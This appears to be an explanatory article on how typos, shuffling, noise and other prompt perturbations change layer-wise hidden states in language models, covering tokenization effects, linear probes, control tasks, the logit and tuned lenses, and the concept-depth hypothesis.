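# How input perturbations change layer-wise representations in large language models

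## What is a layer's representation, and what counts as a perturbation?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and returns a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It processes the prompt through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every fragment of the prompt, and these vectors are called hidden states. An input perturbation is a change that an experimenter makes to the prompt to compare the hidden states or the output before and after. Examples include one wrong letter, a shuffled sentence and a false premise.

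Such comparisons are useful in practice because inputs can contain typing mistakes, scanning errors and deliberate changes by attackers. They also bear on how models organise their computation. One hypothesis is that simple concepts become readable in early layers and harder ones only in deeper layers, and that noise in the prompt makes concepts readable only at even deeper layers. Testing this requires some care in defining what a layer represents and what a given edit changes.

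### From text to next-token probabilities

Most of the relevant experiments use decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT models, which predict text one fragment at a time from left to right. An example prompt is "a young swan is a", which should continue with "cygnet". This prompt is adapted slightly from a word-guessing task that Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, used to study how models handle typing errors.

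First a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and cuts rare ones into pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un", "h" and "appiness". The words of the swan prompt are all common, so we assume each is one token, for a total of five. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a table learned in training. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

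Now the layers begin. Each has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the prompt, and a feedforward network (also known as an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the existing vector and do not replace it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one layer does this:

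$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\leq i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $X_{\leq i}$ contains the vectors at positions up to and including $i$. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, so the five-token prompt yields 60 hidden states in addition to the five embeddings. The model multiplies the last position's hidden state after the final layer by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the model predicts correctly, the first token of "cygnet" has the highest probability.

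The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred this term in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* because it emphasizes the addition. Information that one layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The hidden state at layer 20 is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the first 20 layers have written. A fact that becomes easy to read at layer 20 may have been in the stream since layer 6, in a form that a simple classifier could not detect.

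This description applies to the standard design, in which each block takes only the latest sum as input. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a newer type of model whose layers can use the separate outputs of earlier layers. "The representation at layer 20" would need a new definition in such a model.

Researchers often give a layer's depth as a fraction, so that layer 6 of 12 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 0.5. Layer numbering can vary even within a paper. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses layer 0 for the embeddings in one analysis and for the first transformer layer in another. An error of one layer is just over 1% of the depth of an 80-layer model, but 8% of the depth of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers.

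### Attention runs one way

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes a set of weights over positions 1 to $i$, mixes the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at $i$. Later positions get no weight at all. In a standard transformer, as *Sightline* (2026) points out, nothing else moves information from one position to another. (Hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with another kind called state-space layers, have a second route.)

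The hidden state for "young" therefore never contains anything about "swan". The last position, where the model has to produce "cygnet", starts with only the embedding of the word "a". Attention has to bring in any information about youth or swans from earlier positions, at one layer or another. This is why experimenters usually measure at the last position. The position they choose is called the readout position. For a word split into several tokens, the word's own last token is another sensible choice, since Kaplan and colleagues found that the model combines the pieces there.

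The one-way flow also means that a perturbation can change hidden states only at the edited position and those after it. Changing "swan" to "goose" leaves the hidden states for "a" and "young" the same at every layer. The average change over a whole prompt therefore depends partly on how early the edit falls, not just on how disruptive it is.

The clean and altered prompts both end in "a", so their embeddings at the readout position are identical, apart from any positional encoding. Any other difference between the two runs can reach that position only through attention. If a curve shows the perturbation appearing several layers up, that depth is therefore partly a result of the architecture.

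### One letter, different tokens

Tokenizers process misspelt words like any other text, so a typo can split a word into more tokens. In Tsuji and colleagues' example, "young" is one token, but adding an "e" gives "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". In Kaplan and colleagues' example, "development" is a single token in their model, but a one-letter typo splits it into three or four. Without the "p", for instance, it becomes "de", "vel" and "oment". From the edit onwards, the tokens in the original and edited prompts no longer match position by position.

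| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | a | young | swan | is | a | |
| Typo | a | you | neg | swan | is | a |
| Split, spelt correctly | a | y | oung | swan | is | a |

Comparing the hidden states at position 3 now means comparing the state for "swan" with the state for "neg". Part of the difference would come from the tokens being different, rather than from any decline in how well the model represents the sentence's meaning.

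Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that changing one character alters more tokens than deleting a whole word. Across five tokenizer families, at a noise rate of 10%, a character change altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while a word deletion altered 1.0 to 1.7. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that typos tend to do more harm when a tokenizer keeps whole words as single tokens, because one slip breaks a familiar unit into unfamiliar ones. But when Tao and colleagues compared edits that altered the same number of tokens, word edits moved the representation about three times as far as character edits, because losing a content word also removes meaning.

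Researchers have a few imperfect ways around the misalignment. Chan and colleagues cut every input to 128 tokens, which makes the two sets of hidden states the same size but, as they acknowledge, does not make position 40 in one correspond to position 40 in the other. Reading only the last position avoids the problem but ignores the rest of the prompt. Tsuji and colleagues added a control, shown in the bottom row of the table, that kept the spelling correct but forced the tokenizer to use as many tokens as the typo had produced, so that "young" became "y" and "oung". Activity that appears with the typo but not with the split is then a response to the wrong letter rather than just to the word being split.

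Such forced splits are also perturbations, and a base model and a chat model may react to them differently. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) fed models text cut into single characters and found that models straight from pretraining could not continue it sensibly, while versions with later training on instructions and answers mostly could. Splitting one word is far milder, so the split control is probably mild enough for its purpose.

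### Sorting perturbations by what they change

Published classifications tend to sort edits by the size of the unit changed or by the part of the prompt involved. *PromptRobust* (2023) uses character, word, sentence and semantic levels, while *Brittlebench* (2026) separates word manipulation, augmentation, padding and paraphrase. For studying layers, it seems more useful to sort edits by what they destroy and what they leave for the model to use.

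| What changes | Example | Do the tokens still line up? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | a youneg swan is a | Usually not |
| Tokens | a carpet swan is a | Yes, if one token replaces one token |
| Word order | swan a young is a | Same number, different places |
| Added noise | a young ## swan @ is a | Not after the first addition |
| Wording, meaning kept | a juvenile swan is a | Only by luck |
| Content | a young goose is a | Sometimes |

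A spelling error doesn't change the correct answer but makes it harder to reach. Random token substitution may remove the evidence for the answer, leaving deeper layers nothing to recover. Shuffling keeps every token but damages the grammar. An edit to the content changes the correct answer (if the edited question asks about a young goose, the answer becomes "gosling"), so the hidden states of a well-functioning model should shift a lot. False statements are also content edits. Irrelevant sentences, which *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists as a way to distract a model, are harder to classify because they add content without changing the answer.

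Deciding whether an edit preserves meaning takes judgment. *Brittlebench* had three expert annotators check samples of the edits most likely to change a question's meaning or make it unanswerable, including typos, merged words and deleted stopwords such as "the". Automatic synonym replacement also needs checking, because a dictionary synonym may not fit the sentence.

The same noise rate can do very different amounts of damage depending on the type of perturbation, so it is a poor basis for ranking perturbations by severity. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, a 30% rate gives each character a 30% chance of replacement under character noise, and each token a 30% chance under token substitution. A five-letter word therefore has about an 83% chance of at least one attempted change under character noise (1 − 0.7⁵), while a single token has a 30% chance under token substitution.

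Perturbations also differ in how they are chosen. Random noise simulates accidental errors, whereas a person or algorithm selects an adversarial edit because it does harm. An edit can combine the two, because either its location or its replacement can be random. Tsuji and colleagues ranked the tokens of each definition by their importance for the right answer, then inserted a random letter or digit into the top-ranked ones. In their adversarial test, Chan and colleagues picked locations at random and used an attack called HotFlip to choose the replacements. HotFlip uses the model's gradients (the sensitivity of its error to each input vector) to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tries them, and keeps the one that raises the error most. The study's control puts a random token in the same places, which isolates the effect of choosing the replacement.

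### Three ways to study a layer, and two scores

Experimenters can try to read a label from a layer's hidden states with a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input) or the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer. They can also compare the layer's hidden states on perturbed and clean inputs with geometric measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score, and intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the vectors really vary. A third method is activation patching, in which experimenters restore a clean hidden state or component output in the middle of a perturbed run and check whether the output recovers.

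The geometry of a model's layers and the behavior of its outputs need not agree. Tao and colleagues found that middle-layer geometry differed widely between model families, even though their outputs degraded almost identically when words were missing from the input.

Studies often report probe results as an AUC (area under the curve). For a probe that scores statements for truth, the AUC is the probability that a randomly picked true statement scores higher than a randomly picked false one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guesswork. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses AUC to evaluate its truth probes on altered text. AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so if noise lowers every score by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but accuracy can drop sharply because it relies on a fixed cut-off. Accuracy and AUC results from different studies may therefore seem to conflict even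 when they describe the same hidden states.

For outputs the usual score is negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It measures how improbable the model found each token of a text, on average:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the $T$ tokens of the text, and $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to token $t$ given the tokens before it. A higher NLL means worse prediction. In tests by Chan and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2 had an NLL of 3.92 on clean Wikipedia text, or a typical probability of about 1 in 50 for the correct token. At a 30% rate, synonym substitution raised the NLL to 5.43 (about 1 in 230) and random token substitution raised it to 8.57 (about 1 in 5,300).

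NLL can fall as text gets noisier. Under character noise, it rose to 7.21 at the 30% rate and then fell to 6.73 at 50%, even though the text the model then generated strayed further from the clean version. This is probably because NLL is averaged over tokens, and badly corrupted text breaks into many very short ones. A random character is one of fewer than a hundred candidates, while a random token is one of about 50,000, so gibberish made of single letters is easier to predict per token than gibberish made of random tokens.

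## How do researchers find which layers hold the information a task needs?

The standard method is to train a linear probe on each layer to predict a property of the prompt, such as whether a film review is positive. Researchers then plot the probes' accuracy against depth to see where the property becomes easy to read. Most claims about which layer holds a piece of information are based on these curves, whose shape depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the model.

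### One classifier per layer

Researchers in language processing and in image recognition introduced the method independently in 2016. In image recognition, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because each measures its own layer without affecting the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block.

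For a language model the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect prompts and label each one, say 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one.
2. Run every prompt through the model and save the hidden state at the readout position after each layer.
3. For each layer separately, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state, using most of the prompts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining prompts and plot the result against depth.

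Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Training one probe per layer, counting the embeddings as layer 0, requires 33 probes with 4,096 weights each.

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, fitted each probe by minimising this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[y_k \log \sigma(\theta^\top x_k) + (1-y_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x_k)\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{j}\theta_j^2$$

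Here $n$ is the number of training prompts, $x_k$ is the hidden state of prompt $k$ at the layer being probed, and $y_k$ is its label. The vector $\theta$ holds the probe's weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum $\theta^\top x_k$ into a probability between 0 and 1. With more than two labels, softmax replaces $\sigma$. The first part of the formula is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The second part, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Jin and colleagues trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the rest. They used curves made this way to define concept depth, which is how deep in the model a probe must be placed to read a concept well.

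A rising curve means that information about the prompt is becoming easier for the probe to use, not that the model is learning more about the prompt. The model computes each layer's hidden states from those of the layer before, so a layer as a whole can't contain anything about the prompt that the previous layer lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion. The raw code of the image file contains at least as much information as the picture on the screen, but only the picture lets a person spot the lion quickly.

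A single position is different because attention brings in information from earlier positions. A linear classifier's accuracy at the last token can therefore rise across layers either because the relevant information has arrived there or because the model has converted it into a form the classifier can read, and we can't tell which from the accuracy curve alone.

### Reading one position or averaging them all

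*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much the readout position matters. The researchers trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven models. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote pairs of short passages with matching sentence structure, only one of which implied the concept. In one pair for ambition, one speaker aims to reach a million followers, while the other just needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o also relabelled the passages, and the researchers kept only pairs whose two labels differed, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 passages per concept.

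Before any layer of Llama-3-8B had run, probe accuracy on the last token's embedding was close to 50%, or chance, as expected, because the last token is often just a punctuation mark. For ambition, accuracy at the last token rose to 81% after layer 1, 91% after layer 15 and 92% after layer 32. But when Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the tokens, a probe reached 87% without using any layers.

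The jump from about 50% to 81% therefore can't be evidence that the first layer computes the concept of ambition. The information was already in the words, and much of the jump probably comes from attention moving it to the last position. Averaging over tokens also gave better results than using the last token alone at most later layers, although the gap narrowed with depth.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compared the two readouts in larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and reported a similar pattern. Its results suggest that averaging makes contextual signals available in earlier layers, while the last token needs deeper layers to gather the same context. But averages were less stable and had no overall advantage, so the study used the last token for its remaining analysis.

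Averaging can also do worse. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of which tasks a chat model prefers. In Gemma-3-27B, averaging over the words of the task worked clearly less well than using the special tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. This seems reasonable because the model has to compute a preference about the task, whereas ambition often shows in the vocabulary.

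A probe fitted at one token position may not work at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied a last-token probe to every token in the text and took the highest score. This did worse than scoring the last token alone in every comparison, which the study attributes to the probe failing to transfer between positions. Averaging raised the AUC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, which was not statistically significant.

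### Probe size, data and class balance

A linear probe can only separate two groups of hidden states with a flat boundary, while a small neural network, or MLP probe, can use a curved one. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained both kinds at each layer to test whether the model encodes a property linearly. If only the MLP probe succeeds, the information is there but encoded nonlinearly.

Even among linear probes, size can change which layer looks best. Abdelwahab and colleagues made smaller probes by compressing the hidden states with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. These are their accuracies for democracy at the last token:

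| Layer of Llama-3-8B | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| 15 | 72% | 74% | 80% | 96% |
| 32 | 86% | 89% | 92% | 95% |

A probe with 80 weights scores 8 points higher at layer 1 than at layer 15, but a probe with all 4,096 weights scores 17 points higher at layer 15. The standard deviations were at most 3 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. At layer 1, the full-size probe probably overfits because it has only about 7,200 training passages for its 4,096 weights. At layer 15, the compression used for the smaller probe seems to discard directions that vary little overall but separate the two classes well. Whether democracy appears early or late in this model therefore depends on the size of the probe.

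The amount of training data matters for the same reason. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to distinguish ten emotions, and accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, had only 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits. When hidden states have thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit 59 statements perfectly whatever their labels, so accuracy on the training statements doesn't show whether the hidden states encode the traits. They therefore trained on 59 statements, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every statement. Each statement still changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, which makes small differences between layers hard to interpret.

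The accuracy a probe can reach without using the hidden state depends on class balance. If 90% of the prompts have the same label, a probe that always gives that label is 90% accurate. The study of ambition and democracy uses matched pairs, so this baseline is 50%. AUC also avoids the effect of imbalance, because guessing scores 0.5 regardless of the balance.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is a trained model, so it may solve the task without much help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. A probe that predicts parts of speech might have found a general marker for nouns in the hidden states, or it might just recognise each word and remember that "swan" is a noun. To measure how well the probe can memorise, the experimenter gives every word a random tag that stays the same each time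 the word occurs. "Swan" might always be tagged as a verb and "young" as a preposition. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, so a new probe trained on them has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe scores 0.90 on the real task and 0.55 on random labels, while another scores 0.95 and 0.88. The second probe is more accurate, but its selectivity (the difference between its two scores) is only 0.07, so memorisation could account for most of its accuracy. The first probe has a selectivity of 0.35, so its accuracy is better evidence about the representation.

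Hewitt and Liang found gaps of this kind in ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while an MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate, but its selectivity was more than 21 points lower. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to regularise probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

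Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can use it more. The same seems true of early layers in transformers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identify the input token best in the earliest layers, although readability did not then decline smoothly with depth. A concept that correlates with particular words may therefore appear to be encoded in early layers because those words are easy to read there.

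*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a probe can score well on random labels by using information in the representation. Its method, which gives the model the probing task through a prompt, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, although other evidence suggested that the method itself had learned little. The random tag depends only on the word, which the hidden state encodes, so a probe that extracts information well from hidden states should do fairly well on the control task. I therefore wouldn't treat low selectivity (a small gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control) as proof that a probe learned the task itself instead of using what the representation encodes. Low selectivity does show that word identity could have been enough for the probe's score on the real task.

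Later studies often run a weaker check under the same name. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training passages and then scored the probe on the true labels of the test passages. Accuracy fell to around 50% in every layer of every model. *From Encoding to Generation* used a similar check and got 10.6%, where chance was 10%. Such results help rule out mistakes like test passages leaking into the training set. They are little evidence about memorisation, because a probe of any size that learns random labels will score at chance on true ones. Hewitt and Liang's control task works because each word keeps the same random tag in the test set as in the training set.

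Experimenters can adapt the rule to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would correct that run's answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

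Untrained networks provide another useful control. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small handwritten-digit recognition network before training it, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. Some improvement with depth can therefore come from the architecture alone.

### What is left for depth to explain if the words give the label away?

A bag-of-words classifier uses which words a text contains but not their order, and it involves no language model. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection as a whole. In *From Encoding to Generation*, TF-IDF identified the right emotion 54.6% of the time and a probe on the token embeddings 54.5%, while a probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%. Chance was 10%, so the words alone account for 44.6 of the 53.6 points by which layer 11 beat chance, and the layers added the other 9.

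How much hidden states add over word counts depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that TF-IDF detected toxic text and jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98, because these texts contain telltale slurs and stock attack phrases. For sentiment, it reached only 0.83, against 0.97 for a method using hidden states. A classifier that counts words separately can mistake "not bad" for criticism because it doesn't account for how "not" changes the meaning of "bad".

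*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested this more directly with 220 requests written so that their wording pointed to the wrong label. The labels described which capabilities a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 79% of the targeted labels right, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that used only the text. One of those classifiers used sentence embeddings from another neural network, so the probes outperformed more than simple word counts.

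The ambition study also provides evidence that averaging words isn't enough. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories per concept, each 32 sentences long, with the concept present in only two sentences. The last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell again afterwards. A running average of the hidden states didn't show this pattern, because the many unrelated words diluted the few relevant ones. But a running average over the story is a rather weak baseline. Comparing the probe with an average over just the current sentence would be a fairer test of whether the model does more than collect words.

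*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that its best layer beats both the most common label and a classifier trained on the question's text. For claims about depth, it makes sense to apply this rule at every layer. On ambition, the averaged embeddings would give a baseline of 87%, and the last-token probe would beat it by only 4 or 5 points at layers 15 and 32. What the layers compute must still explain that gain and how the information reaches the last position, but neither would mean that the concept first appears in the middle of the network.

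### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Probes need labels, and the experimenter has to decide in advance what to look for. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs neither. It applies the model's output step to an intermediate hidden state as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^l) = \text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U$$

The logit lens turns an intermediate state into next-token probabilities by applying LayerNorm (the rescaling before the model's output step), the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and softmax. For "a young swan is a", the lens might favour "bird" after layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 and the first token of "cygnet" after layer 10. The method can work because the residual stream is a running sum, so an intermediate state may already resemble the final one.

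The logit lens is often unreliable because the format of the hidden states drifts from layer to layer, while the unembedding matrix it uses is fitted to the format of the last layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that on one example text the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. The lens was also biased towards certain tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

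The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x^l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x^l + b_l)$$

Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to make the lens's output match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The resulting predictions were less biased and more accurate than those of the logit lens in every model family they tested.

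Both lenses differ from a probe in what they predict. A probe for truth is trained on statements labeled true or false, and it can succeed even if the model goes on to give a false answer. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, including its mistakes. This makes it less likely to pick up information that the model ignores, even though $A_l$ would have almost 17 million entries in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, compared with 4,096 weights for a probe. But a lens only shows information as a next-token prediction. If a review is positive and the next word is "the", a probe may detect the sentiment at a layer where neither lens shows it.

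Early layers are hard to interpret with either lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common tokens dominate the tuned lens's early predictions, while most of the logit lens's early predictions fall outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The paper describes the logit lens as hard to trust in these layers. Researchers using the tuned lens need to check that its translation step hasn't simply learned to predict common tokens when the hidden state contains little useful information. A perturbation that seems to delay the correct prediction by a few layers under one lens could have a different apparent effect under the other.

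### A readable label may go unused

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, distinguishes questions about a model's structure from questions about its decisions. Probe accuracy is evidence about structure. If a probe scores 95% at layer 20, a linear classifier can recover the label from the hidden states there, but layer 21 may not use that information.

In Harada and Hamada's personality study, the model's answers evidently depended on more than the directions the probe was reading. The probe could read the five traits well by a depth of about 0.2, and they stayed readable through to the last layer. Harada and Hamada then forced neurons associated with a chosen trait to extreme values. For some traits, this moved the probe's reading to the chosen trait in more than 80% of trials. When the model had to name the trait itself, the same kind of intervention shifted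 its answers by up to roughly 50%. The effect also varied more between traits and caused more changes to untargeted traits.

To check the tuned lens causally, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden states that most affected its predictions and removed them while the model ran. These directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe can read, so researchers need an intervention such as activation patching to test this.

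## Do harder concepts appear in deeper layers when the prompt is clean?

With clean prompts, harder concepts do appear in deeper layers to some extent. In the study that named this idea, probes on Gemma and LLaMA models could predict most of the easy labels well a quarter of the way through the model, but the harder labels only half or two-thirds of the way through. Probe accuracy on the hard labels then fell towards the last layer, and some of the apparent differences in depth come from how the study sorted its datasets and measured its accuracy curves.

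The idea that models process surface features in earlier layers and meaning in later ones predates today's chat models. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues probed models such as BERT, a bidirectional encoder. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* cites their work as showing that different linguistic properties peak at different layers. In a January 2025 COLING paper, Jin and colleagues extended the idea to decoder-only models and to whole tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or judging a claim. They proposed that more complex concepts typically need deeper layers.

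### Nine models and nine yes-or-no tasks

Jin and colleagues probed two Gemma models, two LLaMA-2 models and five Qwen models. The smallest has 0.5 billion parameters and the largest 14 billion, and they have between 18 and 40 layers. Each of the nine datasets asks for one of two labels:

- **Facts:** Cities has statements such as "The city of Lodz is in the Dominican Republic". CommonClaim has general claims (one is that a chicken has two right wings), and Counterfact has more varied and often more obscure statements.
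- **Emotion:** STSA and IMDb contain film reviews, Sarcasm contains news headlines, and HateEval contains tweets that may or may not be hate speech.
- **Reasoning:** StrategyQA asks questions that need several unstated steps, such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a war that lasted from 1945 to 1946. Coinflip describes people who do or don't turn over a coin and asks if it is still heads up.

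To gauge difficulty separately, the researchers asked three chat models (LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-7B-Instruct) every question and averaged their accuracy. The table shows these averages alongside the probe results for Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Dataset | Chat models, asked directly | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 67% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
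| Coinflip | 0.592 | 0.690 | 0.605 | 0.765 | 0.880 | 0.570 |
| CommonClaim | 0.649 | 0.737 | 0.719 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.759 |
| Sarcasm | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.885 | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.862 |
| StrategyQA | 0.697 | 0.519 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.733 | 0.604 |
| Counterfact | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.696 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.729 |
| HateEval | 0.764 | 0.737 | 0.795 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.820 |
| STSA | 0.912 | 0.668 | 0.890 | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.920 |
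| Cities | 0.920 | 0.590 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| IMDb | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.938 |

Jin and colleagues saw three shapes of accuracy curve across their nine models. On Cities, STSA, IMDb and Sarcasm, accuracy rises sharply and then levels off. On CommonClaim and HateEval, it is close to its final value almost from the start. On Counterfact, StrategyQA and Coinflip, it rises more slowly or stays lower. The curves for StrategyQA and Coinflip, the two reasoning datasets, also tend to be bell-shaped, with a peak in the middle layers. The researchers called the last three datasets complex and the other six easy.

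They treated 0.7 as the accuracy at which a model effectively understands a concept, and probe accuracy on StrategyQA rarely stays above it. Probes on Gemma-7B, Qwen-7B and both LLaMA models passed 0.7 on StrategyQA around the middle layers, with a best score of 0.763 in LLaMA-13B. Accuracy fell back below 0.7 by the last layer in all four models.

The bell shape rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which each extra layer makes hard concepts easier to read. In LLaMA-13B, the best sampled layer for all three complex datasets was at half depth, and Coinflip accuracy then fell from 0.825 to 0.645 by the last layer. The results could support a narrower claim about the first half or two-thirds of the stack, where hard labels seem to lag behind easy ones.

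### Jumping points and converging points

To compare whole curves, Jin and colleagues reduced each one to two numbers. Both start from the variation rate, which is the accuracy at layer $i$ divided by the accuracy at the layer before:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{i-1}}$$

$$J = \min\left\{\frac{i}{d} : \beta_i \geq 1.1\right\} \qquad C = \max\left\{\frac{i}{d} : |\beta_i - 1| < 0.03\right\}$$

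Here $d$ is the number of layers. The jumping point $J$ is the depth where accuracy first grows by at least 10% in one step. Jin and colleagues describe the converging point $C$ as the depth where accuracy levels off or starts to fall.

The formula for $C$ doesn't match that description. Suppose a ten-layer model, with layers numbered from 0, has accuracies of 0.50, 0.52, 0.60, 0.75, 0.88, 0.92, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.92. The first step of at least 10% leads into layer 2, so the jumping point is 0.2. The curve visibly levels off at layer 6, a depth of 0.6. But the formula takes the maximum, so it selects the last layer with a small change, layer 9, and returns 0.9. Any curve that ends flat gets a value near 1, wherever its plateau began.

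Jin and colleagues report early converging points for datasets whose accuracy hardly changes. The printed formula would give those datasets the latest possible converging points, so the plotted values probably come from a different rule, such as taking the first layer of the final plateau.

Even with that repair, the jumping and convergence points both depend on how many layers the model has. Suppose accuracy rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 over the first quarter of the layers. In an 18-layer model like Gemma-2B, each step adds about 0.09, and the first step passes the 1.1 threshold. In a 40-layer model like LLaMA-13B, each step adds 0.04, so the largest ratio between consecutive layers is 1.08 and the curve has no jumping point. If accuracy instead rose from 0.7 to 0.9 over the same stretch, the 40-layer model's curve would count as flat from the first step, because 0.72 divided by 0.70 is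 less than 1.03. The 18-layer model's curve would count as flat only after the rise ended.

This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that larger models converge earlier and reach higher peaks. Larger models usually have more layers, so they could appear to converge earlier even if their curves had exactly the same shape. Jin and colleagues mention differing layer counts themselves, as the reason why the converging points for IMDb fluctuate across the Qwen models. (The other exception they note in the Qwen family is Coinflip, on which larger models converged later.)

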